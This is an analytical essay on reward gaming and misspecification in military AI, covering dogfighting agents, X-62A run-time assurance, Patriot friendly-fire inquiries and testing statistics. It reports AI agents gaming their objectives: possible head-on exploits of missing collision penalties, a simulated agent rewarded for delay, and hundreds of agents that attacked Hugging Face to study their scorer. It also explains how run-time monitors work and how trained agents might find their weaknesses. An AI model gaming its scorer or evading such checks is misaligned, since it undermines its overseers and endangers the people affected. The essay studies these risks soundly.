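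For the aggressive shooter, the two shot terms varied from 2 to 4 points and were largest at close range.

The first two terms determine whether a policy learns to attack head-on. Let θ run from 0, when the agent's nose points at the opponent, to 1, when it points directly away. Let φ run from 0, when the agent is directly behind the opponent, to 1, when it is directly in front. The relative-position term is

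(θ − 2) × S(φ) − θ + 1,

where S is a smooth switch that is nearly 0 for small φ and nearly 1 for large φ. Behind the opponent, this comes to about 1 − θ, so the agent earns more the better it aims. In front of the opponent, it comes to about −1 however well the agent aims. The shooters' aim term, −θ^(4/9), doesn't contain φ at all.

Suppose an agent has its opponent in its sights at 2,000 feet and the opponent is not aiming back. If we leave out the small closing term, the control-zone policy earns 1 + 3 = 4 points from behind and −1 + 3 = 2 points from the front. The conservative shooter earns 3 points either way. Pope and colleagues report that the shooters therefore learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. The selector's reward also left φ out of its aim term, and it weighted the shot terms at 5 instead of 3. The penalty for getting too close was meant to prevent overshooting,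 so it applied only behind the opponent and did not discourage collisions from the front.

These terms explain Lockheed's agent. They can't explain Heron's, which another company trained.

The researchers also recorded how each fight ended, which makes some kinds of gaming easier to spot. The version that Lockheed entered won 191 of 300 test fights, 183 by gunfire and 8 because the opponent flew below the minimum altitude. If many more wins had come from opponents flying too low, the agent might have been exploiting weak opponents' trouble with altitude instead of learning to shoot.

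DeMay and colleagues warn that intermediate rewards tend to encourage behaviour that is unintended or "not in the spirit of the game". For the laboratory's best agents, they relied instead on gradually harder tasks and on *self-play*, in which an agent fights earlier versions of itself. This leaves fewer intermediate rewards to exploit, but the agent can still exploit the final score.

### Good tactic or gaming?

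The Center for Public Integrity described the contest as three days of "playing chicken". Fighter pilots seldom make head-on gun attacks. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022) sets compulsory rules for air-to-air training, which reportedly forbid such attacks because the two aircraft might collide.

Heron's agent may simply have found a good tactic. DARPA asked for agents that could win dogfights under published rules, which allowed a shot from any direction. Training rules exist to keep pilots alive during practice, so breaking them in a simulator doesn't show that a tactic would be bad in war. GTRI treats the head-on shots as a sign of how much the agent had learned on its own, since the manoeuvre is difficult.

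The agent may instead have exploited what the score left out. Pope and colleagues mention only gunfire and flying too low as ways to lose health, not collisions. By contrast, the agent in *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* gets no final reward for ramming. The AlphaDogfight score also added no extra penalty for losing one's own aircraft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that charging head-on wins 80 fights in 100 and loses 20, while a patient approach wins 60, loses 5 and draws 35. Charging scores higher on wins minus losses, by 60 to 55. If losing an aircraft counts three times as much as destroying one, the patient approach scores higher, by 45 to 20.

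The tactic also depended on exact data. If a sensor placed the opponent 50 feet to one side of its true position, the opponent would be outside the 1-degree cone of an agent firing from 2,000 feet.

Whether this was gaming therefore depends on what the contest was for, as it did with Eurisko's fleets. Heron's agent did what DARPA asked of a contest entry, but the contest was misspecified as a test of whether such agents were ready for combat, and the 5–0 score overstates what the agent could have done in a real aircraft. For weapons, I find it more useful to treat the contest as a test of readiness, because a military that bought an agent based on this score would get a tactic that relied on perfect information and free replacement aircraft.

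### Learned agents in a real F-16

Pope and colleagues found that running the same network on a different graphics processor could change who won a fight. Given the same inputs, the outputs differed by about one millionth, and at 50 decisions per second these differences grew until some wins became losses. The researchers fixed this by cutting off the extra decimal places, but the differences between a real aircraft and its simulated model are much larger.

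DARPA's next step, the Air Combat Evolution programme, put learned agents in the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 also known as VISTA. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) dates the first flights to early December 2022. A safety pilot was on board, and the agents fought simulated adversaries with simulated weapons. A Lockheed release in ASDNews' *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023) reports that an agent controlled the aircraft for more than 17 hours of flight.

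Edwards Air Force Base, where the aircraft flies, reports more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. DefenseScoop (2024) dates those flights from December 2022 to September 2023, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* puts all of them before the dogfights.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. According to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, the team moved from defensive to offensive manoeuvres and then to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds from meeting. The programme manager, Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, declined to say who won, because the results are classified.

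The X-62A agents still didn't have to find their opponent. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) explains that they received the adversary's data directly, perhaps fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors may produce megabits per second. Search, an Air Force test pilot, also writes that the aircraft had not faced uncooperative adversaries or contested conditions such as the loss of GPS.

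### From training rules to constraints

In the programme's early simulations, agents consistently beat human pilots. But those simulations had no rule "not to break the airplane", as Hefron put it to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and the team added structural limits only later, before live flight. Some of the simulated victories may have depended on turns that would have overloaded a real aircraft. Nobody has said publicly that an agent learned to exploit the missing limits, but agents can learn to exploit such omissions during training.

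To enforce a training rule, engineers have to express it in quantities the aircraft can measure. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of two aircraft at the same altitude that must stay at least 30 metres apart:

√((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²) − 30 ≥ 0,

where (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) are their positions. Engineers can build such a rule into the agent's training, or into a separate program that overrides the agent. Public accounts of the 2023 dogfights don't specify how they divided the rules between the two. Breaking Defense reports that the team encoded safety algorithms for the agent and sometimes revised the flight-control software within a day.

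The X-62A also kept its "safety trips", a protection that dates from the late 1990s. The Air Current explains that the system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilizes the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said that when this happens, things "still look like they're going bad initially, but then they slowly get better". The trips let the school rate every test as low risk, even with what Gray called "completely unproven robots" at the controls.

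### How run-time assurance works

Safety trips are a form of run-time assurance, in which a simpler program can override the pilot or agent. Hobbs and colleagues separate the *primary controller*, which pursues the mission, from a monitor and a *backup controller*, which handle safety. The system repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The primary controller, a human or a learned agent, proposes a command.
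2. The monitor checks the aircraft's position and motion, and predicts whether a safe way out would remain.
3. If one would remain, the command goes through unchanged.
4. Otherwise, the backup controller changes the command or replaces it with a manoeuvre that engineers have worked out in advance, such as levelling the wings and pulling up.
5. Once the danger has passed, the primary controller may get control back, depending on the design. (The X-62A's safety trips hand control to the human pilot instead.)

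The second step is the hardest, because an aircraft can be within its limits but already unable to stay there. Suppose an aircraft must stay above 1,000 feet and needs 1,500 feet to pull out of a dive. The monitor has to act by 2,500 feet, because if it waits until 1,200 feet, no command can keep the aircraft above the limit.

In May 2016 the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which follows hand-written rules, saved an F-16 student pilot who had passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

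A sudden switch to the backup can disrupt a pilot or agent that needs to fly close to a limit. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler version on the X-62A that blends the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh).

Here *h* is the remaining safety margin, never less than zero, and β sets how early the backup takes effect. If *h* is in seconds and β is 0.7, the backup has about 3 percent of control with 5 seconds left, 50 percent with 1 second left and all of it at zero. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn.

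In 14 tests over five flights in September 2024, a human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, g-force and position. In one test he demanded far more than the permitted 4 g, but the aircraft exceeded the limit only briefly, by fractions of a g. The system passed all 14 tests, although its model treated the aircraft as a single point and ignored wind.

Those tests didn't involve a learned agent. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put run-time assurance over a controller trained by reinforcement learning and had it steer a model of the X-62A away from another aircraft, but only in simulation. In principle, the safety program works the same way whether a person or a network chose the command. But a human pilot tries to break the limits a few times in an afternoon, while an agent in training can try millions of times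 and may find a weakness in the safety program's model.

Run-time assurance also doesn't change the agent's objective. It can stop an agent from colliding with its opponent in a head-on attack, but it can't determine whether the attack is a sensible way to fight. Limits on height and distance are easy to check because instruments measure both. The legality of a target and the purpose of a mission are much harder to express as a quantity that must stay above zero. The War Zone reports that the X-62A's protections also covered some uses of weapons, but a program can enforce such a limit only through something it can measure, such as a permitted firing area.

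### Sensors, missiles and newer aircraft

The X-62A's tests in 2026 have used more realistic tasks. In February, Lockheed announced that its agent for evading missiles had flown more than 100 test points with students from the test pilot school. The Aviationist (2026) quoted the company's claim of "robust sim-to-real transfer", but found it unclear whether engineers had retrained the agents between flights. If they had, some of the success would come from what the agents learned in the air.

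In April the school tested agents that used live data from an infrared sensor. DefenseScoop's *Air Force Test Pilot School* reports 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights. These agents had less complete information than the AlphaDogfight agents, which had perfect information, but an intercept is a simpler task than a dogfight.

Other air forces are testing similar agents. Saab and the German company Helsing announced in June 2025 that Helsing's Centaur agent had controlled a Gripen E fighter on three flights, with a pilot aboard. Centaur, which Helsing trains by reinforcement learning, manoeuvred for long-range missile combat and signalled when the pilot should fire. On the third flight, it faced a real Gripen D.

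The US Air Force wants large numbers of *collaborative combat aircraft*, uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. Two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. Collins Aerospace supplies the YFQ-42A's mission software, and Shield AI supplies the YFQ-44A's. Shield AI bought Heron Systems in 2021, but that doesn't mean the YFQ-44A uses software derived from Heron's dogfighting agent, because "mission autonomy" can mean learned manoeuvring, hand-written rules for navigation and formation flying, or a mixture. The X-62A is easier to classify, since Airman Magazine's *The AI Test Force* describes it as a test bed for machine learning as opposed to rule-based autonomy. It uses learned agents with rule-based safety trips.

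Uncrewed jets have also fired live missiles. Turkey's Kızılelma shot down a target drone in November 2025, and Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat did the same in Australia in December. The crew of another aircraft authorized the Australian shot, so that test checked whether the jet could track and hit a target, not whether a learned agent would choose a good one.

### What the flights reveal about gaming

The best public evidence concerns safety. In a programme video quoted by The War Zone, a speaker said that the 2023 campaign had "no violations of the training rules", and Edwards reports that the safety pilots never needed to disconnect the agent during the dogfights. These are good results for such new software, but there were only 21 flights. Even if none had a violation, that record would be consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true violation rate of up to about 13 percent per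 flight. This calculation also assumes that the same software flew each time, but the team was reprogramming the agents almost daily.

A clean safety record also isn't evidence that an agent pursued the intended goal. An agent could obey every training rule and still win by a tactic that works only because it knows the opponent's exact position. Outsiders can't rule this out without knowing how the agents fought, and the results of the 2023 dogfights are secret.

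Test flights are also a poor place to find unexpected behavior, because engineers plan them to avoid it. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes the precautions for one proposed test of a learned controller in formation flight. Engineers would plan every scenario and try it in simulation before the flight. The aircraft would fly only in good weather, with no adversary. These precautions are sensible, but any exploit the engineers noticed would probably have appeared in simulation, where they could correct it without publishing it.

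Company claims add little evidence. Shield AI's co-founder Brandon Tseng told The War Zone in 2024 that its fighter agent wins 99.9 percent of engagements and that this is "the worst that it will ever be". He didn't specify the opponents, the rules or how many engagements took place in real aircraft. An agent that had learned to exploit a flaw in its simulator could have the same win rate.

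## Accident investigations: whether rule-based weapons face this risk or only learned agents

People disagree about whether weapons that follow hand-written rules can game their objectives. One view is that they cannot, because gaming requires searching for high scores and fixed rules do not search. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar line. It calls for separate regulation of weapons that use modern machine learning, and it treats the Harpy as predictable because its tracking is simple.

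The other view is that rule-based weapons face this risk too, because the wrong object can satisfy any written criterion, and the harm to the people hit is the same whether a search or an accident exposed the gap. ARI's policy report *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lends this view some support, since it counts the Phalanx and Patriot as early examples of autonomy in weapons and attributes brittleness to design rather than to operators.

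The Patriot missile system is the best case for testing the two views, because it shot down two allied aircraft in 2003 and official investigators examined why.

### The Tornado

A Patriot battery detects objects with a radar, classifies them with a computer and launches missiles toward the point where they are predicted to meet the target. Its manufacturer, Raytheon, describes it as automated with a human override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. During the invasion of Iraq, the batteries' job was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, they had no assigned role against aircraft. But they could defend themselves against *anti-radiation missiles*, which home in on a radar's signal much as the Harpy does.

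On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado, the second of a pair, was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew fired, killing both airmen on the Tornado.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of the British board of inquiry. The computer recognized hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an identification signal. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado coming in to land met them. The board concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

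The identification friend or foe (IFF) signal should still have saved the aircraft. A ground station sends a query, and a friendly aircraft automatically replies with a code. An encrypted reply would have prevented the engagement, but the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any query during its mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. A procedure existed for aircraft with broken IFF, but the crew could follow it only if they knew about the fault. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery did not have those codes loaded. The rule treated the lack of a reply as a sign of an enemy, although a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't reply either.

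The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board used "autonomous" to mean that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, but the crew still made the decision to fire.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. FlightGlobal reports that they were newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks. The board considered them fully trained, but found that their training had focused on generic threats and not on spotting false alarms. The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the apparent missile seemed to be aimed at them, so waiting would have been dangerous if it had been real. They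 could veto the engagement, but most of what they knew about the target came from the same computer whose classification they were supposed to check.

American investigators found no negligence and, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), blamed the misidentification on the failed transponder. The British board listed eight contributory factors, and the defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The difference affects the remedy, because repairing that transponder would have protected only one aircraft. Unless the criteria were narrowed, any other friendly aircraft with the same fault could still have matched them.

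### The F/A-18 and targets that did not exist

On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 that was returning to its aircraft carrier, killing the pilot, Lt. Nathan White. Two batteries had reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and their command centre ordered a launch, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Two batteries of the same type may make the same mistake about the same aircraft, so the second report may not have been independent confirmation of the first. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that the summary of the investigation took more than 20 months to be released. The summary did not explain the misidentification.

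Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery, described false ballistic missile tracks in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004). Some had no real object behind them, and others were friendly aircraft. According to the same report, Patriots attacked friendly targets in three of the 12 times they were used. The Defense Science Board's figure is two of 11, where the 11 targets were nine ballistic missiles and two aircraft. The board also lists a third friendly-fire incident, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that it had mistaken for an enemy one.

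The board also judged that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. With some 60 Patriot units in the region, the units had up to 41,000 × 60, or about 2.5 million, chances to observe a friendly flight. Even one wrong shot per million chances would produce two or three shootdowns.

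### Four kinds of failure

In a *malfunction*, the system fails to carry out its own instructions. In a *misclassification*, it assigns an object to the wrong class, whatever the reason. *Misspecification* means that the written criteria differ from what their authors wanted, and *gaming* means that something has found a way to score well that defeats the measure's purpose. One accident can involve several of these.

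The clearest malfunction is an earlier Patriot failure, at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in February 1991. The software counted time in tenths of a second, which a binary computer can store only approximately. Each tenth was off by about 0.000000095 seconds, so after 100 hours of continuous operation, or 3.6 million tenths, the error had grown to 0.34 seconds. A Scud missile travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the battery searched for it in the wrong place and did not fire. The Scud killed 28 American soldiers. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, blames such accidents partly on how militaries buy software. If operators can comment only during final testing, their comments come too late to change the basic design, and the developers have "set end-users up to fail".

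During an exercise in June 1996, the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* was supposed to fire its Phalanx gun at a target towed by an American A-6 aircraft. The gun locked onto the aircraft instead and shot it down, though both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators found that an officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was out of range.

| Case | Malfunction | Misclassification | Misspecification | Gaming |
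|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot at Dhahran, 1991 | Yes, a timing error | No | No | No |
| Phalanx on the *Yūgiri*, 1996 | None established | Yes, the aircraft instead of the towed target | Yes, the profile fitted both | No |
| Tornado, 2003 | Yes, in the aircraft's transponder | Yes, as an anti-radiation missile | Yes, criteria too broad for Iraq | No |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Cause not published | Yes, as a ballistic missile | Cause not published | No sign |
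| Drone in Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Probably, in navigation | None shown | Not if its makers wanted to hit gas tanks | No sign |
| Simulated agent that walked away from its goal | No | No | Yes, it paid for delay | Yes |

New Lines' *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* treats a non-fatal shootdown in 2026 as a warning about AI, but a retired service member interviewed for the article found the incident puzzling. Its cause is not yet known, so it could belong in any category.

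None of the rule-based weapons in the table gamed anything, so the first view is right about the weapons themselves. The distinction also affects how long a correction lasts. If engineers had narrowed the Patriot's criteria, the Tornado would probably have survived, and the correction would have lasted because a Patriot doesn't search for other ways to classify an aircraft as a missile. When engineers correct a learned agent's reward and retrain it, it may find a new exploit. But the second view is right about the harm. Misspecified criteria contributed to the deaths of the Tornado's crew, while no public record shows that a weapon has killed anyone by gaming its reward.

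### Who does the searching

A rule-based weapon doesn't search, but people around it do.

The designers of a rule-based weapon adjust its thresholds and keep the settings that do best in tests. Suppose a broad rule catches 99 percent of missiles and wrongly flags 2 percent of aircraft, while a narrow rule catches 95 percent of missiles and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of aircraft. In a test with equal numbers of missiles and aircraft, the broad rule is right 98.5 percent of the time and the narrow rule 97.45 percent, so the designers choose the broad one. In a war with 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, the broad rule flags 80 friendly aircraft per missile and the narrow rule flags 4. The designers have optimized the test score but undermined the test's purpose, although each of them may have acted sensibly.

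Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a similar problem with learned weapons. Engineers may train a system on data from many climates but test and adjust it only in temperate Europe. Each adjustment improves the European results but may make the system worse in the tropics, where nobody tests it. This trial and error is slower than reinforcement learning, but it can go on for years.

Commanders also choose how to use the weapon. The Defense Science Board judged the Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success, with eight of nine engagements confirmed successful and the ninth probably so. That count leaves out the friendly Tornado and F/A-18 that Patriots shot down. An officer judged only on how many missiles got through would have reason to prefer broad targeting criteria and automatic firing, because shooting down a friendly aircraft would not change that number. Nothing published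 suggests that any officer in 2003 reasoned this way, and the board recommended giving operators more control.

The enemy also searches for weaknesses in the weapon's rules, using decoys that match the target profile or tactics that avoid it. The board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft, but a corridor is another written rule, and an enemy who discovered it could attack along it. An enemy has far fewer attempts than an agent in a simulator and may lose an aircraft each time. But the enemy is trying to defeat the weapon, while a learned agent finds a harmful exploit only if the exploit happens to raise the reward.

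A rule-based weapon can therefore be part of a system that games a measure, even though it can't do this alone. The designers, commanders or enemies who search for ways to exploit the measure can at least explain afterwards what they were trying to achieve.

### How learning enters a weapon

The Patriot's computer classified targets by hand-written criteria. In newer weapons, learning may replace such rules one function at a time.

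Machine learning in weapons usually begins with target recognition. A person chooses the target, and software keeps the drone pointed at it during the final approach, which Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* calls the "last mile". Until recently, this was the only use of machine vision at scale in Russian and Ukrainian drones, according to Meduza. The added risk is that the software loses the target and follows something else, such as a civilian car that passes in front of a tank. Such errors usually happen close to the target the person chose. The recognizer may have learned a misleading pattern in training, like the mud in the earlier tank example, but in flight it cannot change its surroundings to get a higher score.

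The drone's navigation software compares what its camera sees with stored images of the ground, so it can find its way when an enemy jams satellite signals. Not all such software is learned. In an introduction to *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (Gordon, 2026), the editor Nick Turse describes a reported Ukrainian plan to send around 1,000 drones a night against Moscow's airports using this kind of matching. Ukraine had not carried out the plan by late August. Navigation adds the risk that the drone applies a sound target profile in the wrong place, which defeats any limit on where it may attack. If the navigator is also a learned agent that chooses its own route, it can affect whether orders reach it, as in the example of the drone that flew behind a ridge.

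When the software chooses the target, no person reviews the individual object before the attack. By mid-2026 both sides in Ukraine were testing weapons that work this way. Tom's Hardware reports months of self-targeting trials with the V2U, a Russian munition in combat use since February 2025, and Ukrainian tests against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Ukrainian investigators have found or reported the same Nvidia computer in four families of Russian weapons. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that the computer starts at $249 and that Russia can get it through resale markets. But the computer's presence doesn't show whether a weapon's software chooses targets or only follows one that an operator has chosen.

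Even software that chooses targets may not be able to game a reward. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told reporters that the system in the Zaporizhzhia drone was a pre-programmed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects. If he is right, people had decided in advance which categories to attack. They could have chosen badly, but no published account describes the drone as maximizing a reward.

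Gaming becomes a more serious concern when a learned program also makes the plan, because it can then decide which objects to approach, in what order and from which angle, and what to report. In *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, Jacobs describes a demonstration in California by the startup Scout AI. A person typed a command. A model with more than 100 billion parameters, built with the kind of technology behind large language models, then planned the mission and gave tasks to smaller models of about 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and its drones. The vehicle drove to a waypoint and released the drones, one of which found and blew up an unarmed truck without human intervention during the attack.

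The company estimated that the system needed at least another year of development before use. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, said it is hard to verify that such models behave reliably. A test involving one truck on a range is not enough to verify this, and Jacobs does not report how many trials were run or how many failed. The American collaborative combat aircraft may also reach this stage, depending on how much of their mission software is learned.

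### Agents that studied their scorer

The strongest field evidence that learned agents pursue their scores in unwanted ways comes from software, not weapons. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill attacked the AI company Hugging Face. A report from the research organization METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" rather than by stealing the answers.

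Gordon's article uses this break-in to warn about armed drones. The inference is weak for weapons now in use. A loitering munition has no scorer to study after launch, no general-purpose software tools and perhaps an hour of flight. A recognizer like the one reported in Zaporizhzhia can label an image but can't plan how to find out how someone will grade the label. Many of the OpenAI agents had also received tasks that were impossible by mistake, so they could pass only by cheating. A weapon whose targets can be hit doesn't have that particular incentive. One incident, even a large one, also can't show how often agents behave this way.

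The inference is stronger for a planner like Scout AI's, because it is built on the same broad kind of model and gives orders to other software. It would be stronger still if the planner were trained or told to maximize a count of successful strikes and had access to the system that records them. Jacobs reports that Scout AI retrains general models for mission planning and designs its software to follow defined rules of engagement. Jacobs does not explain what the training rewards or who decides whether a strike has succeeded.

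## Limits outside the objective: bounds, tests and international rules

Engineers who can't perfect a weapon's objective can still restrict what the weapon is able to do. A drone that carries two munitions can make at most two bad strikes, whatever it learned in training. In general, if a weapon can make at most K strikes and no strike in its permitted area can harm more than h people, then

total harm ≤ K × h.

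This holds even if nobody knows the weapon's true objective or its error rate. But someone has to know h, which depends on what is in the area. It is close to zero over empty sea, but could be in the hundreds over a city with gas stations and apartment buildings.

### What each limit blocks

A limit works best when a simple program or mechanical part enforces it separately from the software that carries out the mission, as in run-time assurance.

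| Limit | Gaming it blocks | Gaming it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Firing at easy targets of another type, or at the operator | Firing at decoys and anything else that fits the profile |
| Area | Leaving for places where points are easier to earn | Any exploit that works inside the area |
| Duration | Searching until something happens to match | Lowering standards as time runs out |
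| Number of strikes | Earning points by repeating the same attack | Spending every permitted strike on decoys |
| Self-deactivation | Staying active after the mission to earn more points | Anything the weapon does before the timer ends |
| Human approval | Strikes that look wrong to the operator | Bad strikes that look right on the screen |

A drone confined to an area can still strike targets outside it. Suppose a drone must stay inside a square 5 kilometres on a side, but its missiles have a range of 2 kilometres. It can hit targets across about 78 square kilometres, roughly three times the area of the square. If targets are easier to hit just outside the line, a learned agent may patrol the edge, so designers should also limit where it can aim. An enemy could also shift the whole area by faking satellite signals, which would make the drone miscalculate its position.

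A time limit reduces the chance of a false match. In the earlier road example, the recognizer had a 92 percent chance of wrongly flagging at least one of the first 50 civilian vehicles it scanned. If a time limit ends the search after 10 vehicles, the chance falls to 40 percent.

But a deadline can also give a learned agent a reason to take bad shots. Suppose an agent scores one point for a hit, has one munition left, and has a 50 percent chance of finding a launcher that it would hit 90 percent of the time. Waiting is worth 0.45 points, and firing at a doubtful object with a 20 percent chance of scoring is worth 0.2, so the agent waits. In the last minute, waiting is worth nothing, so the agent fires at the doubtful object. Designers can prevent this by enforcing the same minimum confidence until the deadline.

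A cap of one strike per drone does little if a single program directs a thousand drones, so the cap would have to cover the whole group. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a related proposal to define the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

The law on landmines already sets numerical standards for self-deactivation. A 1996 protocol covers anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. At most one in ten may fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that at most one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. A learned agent would need a timer that it can't restart, because restarting the timer could earn it more points.

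The value of human approval depends on how carefully the operator checks. Per 1,000 vehicles on the same road, the recognizer flagged 19 military vehicles and 49 civilian ones. If an operator rejects 80 percent of the civilian vehicles and mistakenly rejects 10 percent of the military ones, 64 percent of the approved strikes are correct. If a hurried operator rejects only 20 percent of the civilian vehicles and the same share of military ones as before, the figure is 30 percent, barely better than the 28 percent with no operator. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that people tend to defer to a machine's output even when it is wrong. It also argues that a military that chooses a faster method of attack can't use the lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. The briefing concerns software that recommends targets to people,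 but an operator who approves a weapon's proposals has much the same task.

All these limits also stop some attacks on real targets, as the operator did by rejecting 10 percent of the military vehicles.

### What the American directive requires

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, usually called Directive 3000.09. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023 without changing its core. Edwards (2023) reports that the directive is meant to prevent unintended engagements by mitigating potential failures.

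An *unintended engagement* is a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. This definition depends on what people intended, not on the written objective, so it covers a strike on a decoy or a bystander whether the cause was a malfunction, a bad target profile or gaming. But it doesn't cover gaming in which the agent attacks only intended targets. If a commander allows attacks on both trucks and launchers, an agent that fires only at trucks because they are easier to hit commits no unintended engagement.

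The directive requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, followed by realistic tests showing that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts and uses practical countermeasures. When engineers change the software, they must check that the change has not damaged the weapon's safety features. This includes retraining a learned agent, which can affect behaviour unrelated to the fault that prompted it.

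The weapon must also complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The directive sets no maximum time or area, so the protection depends on the limits commanders choose.

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can include deciding when and where to launch. It doesn't require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden attack are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for an urgent military need.

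On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, CSIS reports. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon had not released a new version by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*.

### What tests can find

Suppose a weapon completes 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

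p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

or about 1 percent. A weapon with a higher failure rate would pass all 300 trials less than 5 percent of the time, so testers can rule out such rates at the 95 percent confidence level. This is the *rule of three*. After n trials without a failure, the upper limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

The true rate may be much lower than 1 percent, or even zero, but 300 trials can't show that. At 1 percent, 10,000 uses would produce about 100 failures. Testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to lower the limit to one in 10,000, which would take more than eight years at ten flights a day. A simulator can run that many trials quickly, but any errors in the simulator would make the results less reliable.

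If the weapon fails once in 300 trials, the upper limit rises to about 1.6 percent. Engineers might then fix the fault and count the 299 successes toward the new version. This isn't justified for a learned agent, because retraining may have changed its behavior in those 299 cases too.

Trials of a learned agent are often not independent, because the same network responds in nearly the same way to nearly identical inputs. Running ten scenarios 30 times each may therefore reveal little more than running each once. With only ten independent trials, the upper limit is 26 percent.

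Selecting the version that passes also undermines the calculation. Suppose engineers train 20 versions that each fail 1 percent of the time, and test each version 300 times. Each version has about a 5 percent chance of passing every test, but there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will. If the engineers field that version and report only its record, they have optimized another proxy, the test result.

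The trials must also resemble the weapon's actual use, which is difficult because the enemy helps determine the conditions. Suppose a drone makes a bad strike in 0.1 percent of missions without decoys and 20 percent of missions with them. If none of the trials include decoys, the drone has a 74 percent chance of passing all 300. If the enemy then uses decoys against 30 percent of the drone's missions, the rate of bad strikes is about 6 percent. Once the enemy sees that decoys work and uses them against every mission, the rate rises to 20 percent, even though the drone hasn't changed and the trials correctly measured its performance without decoys.

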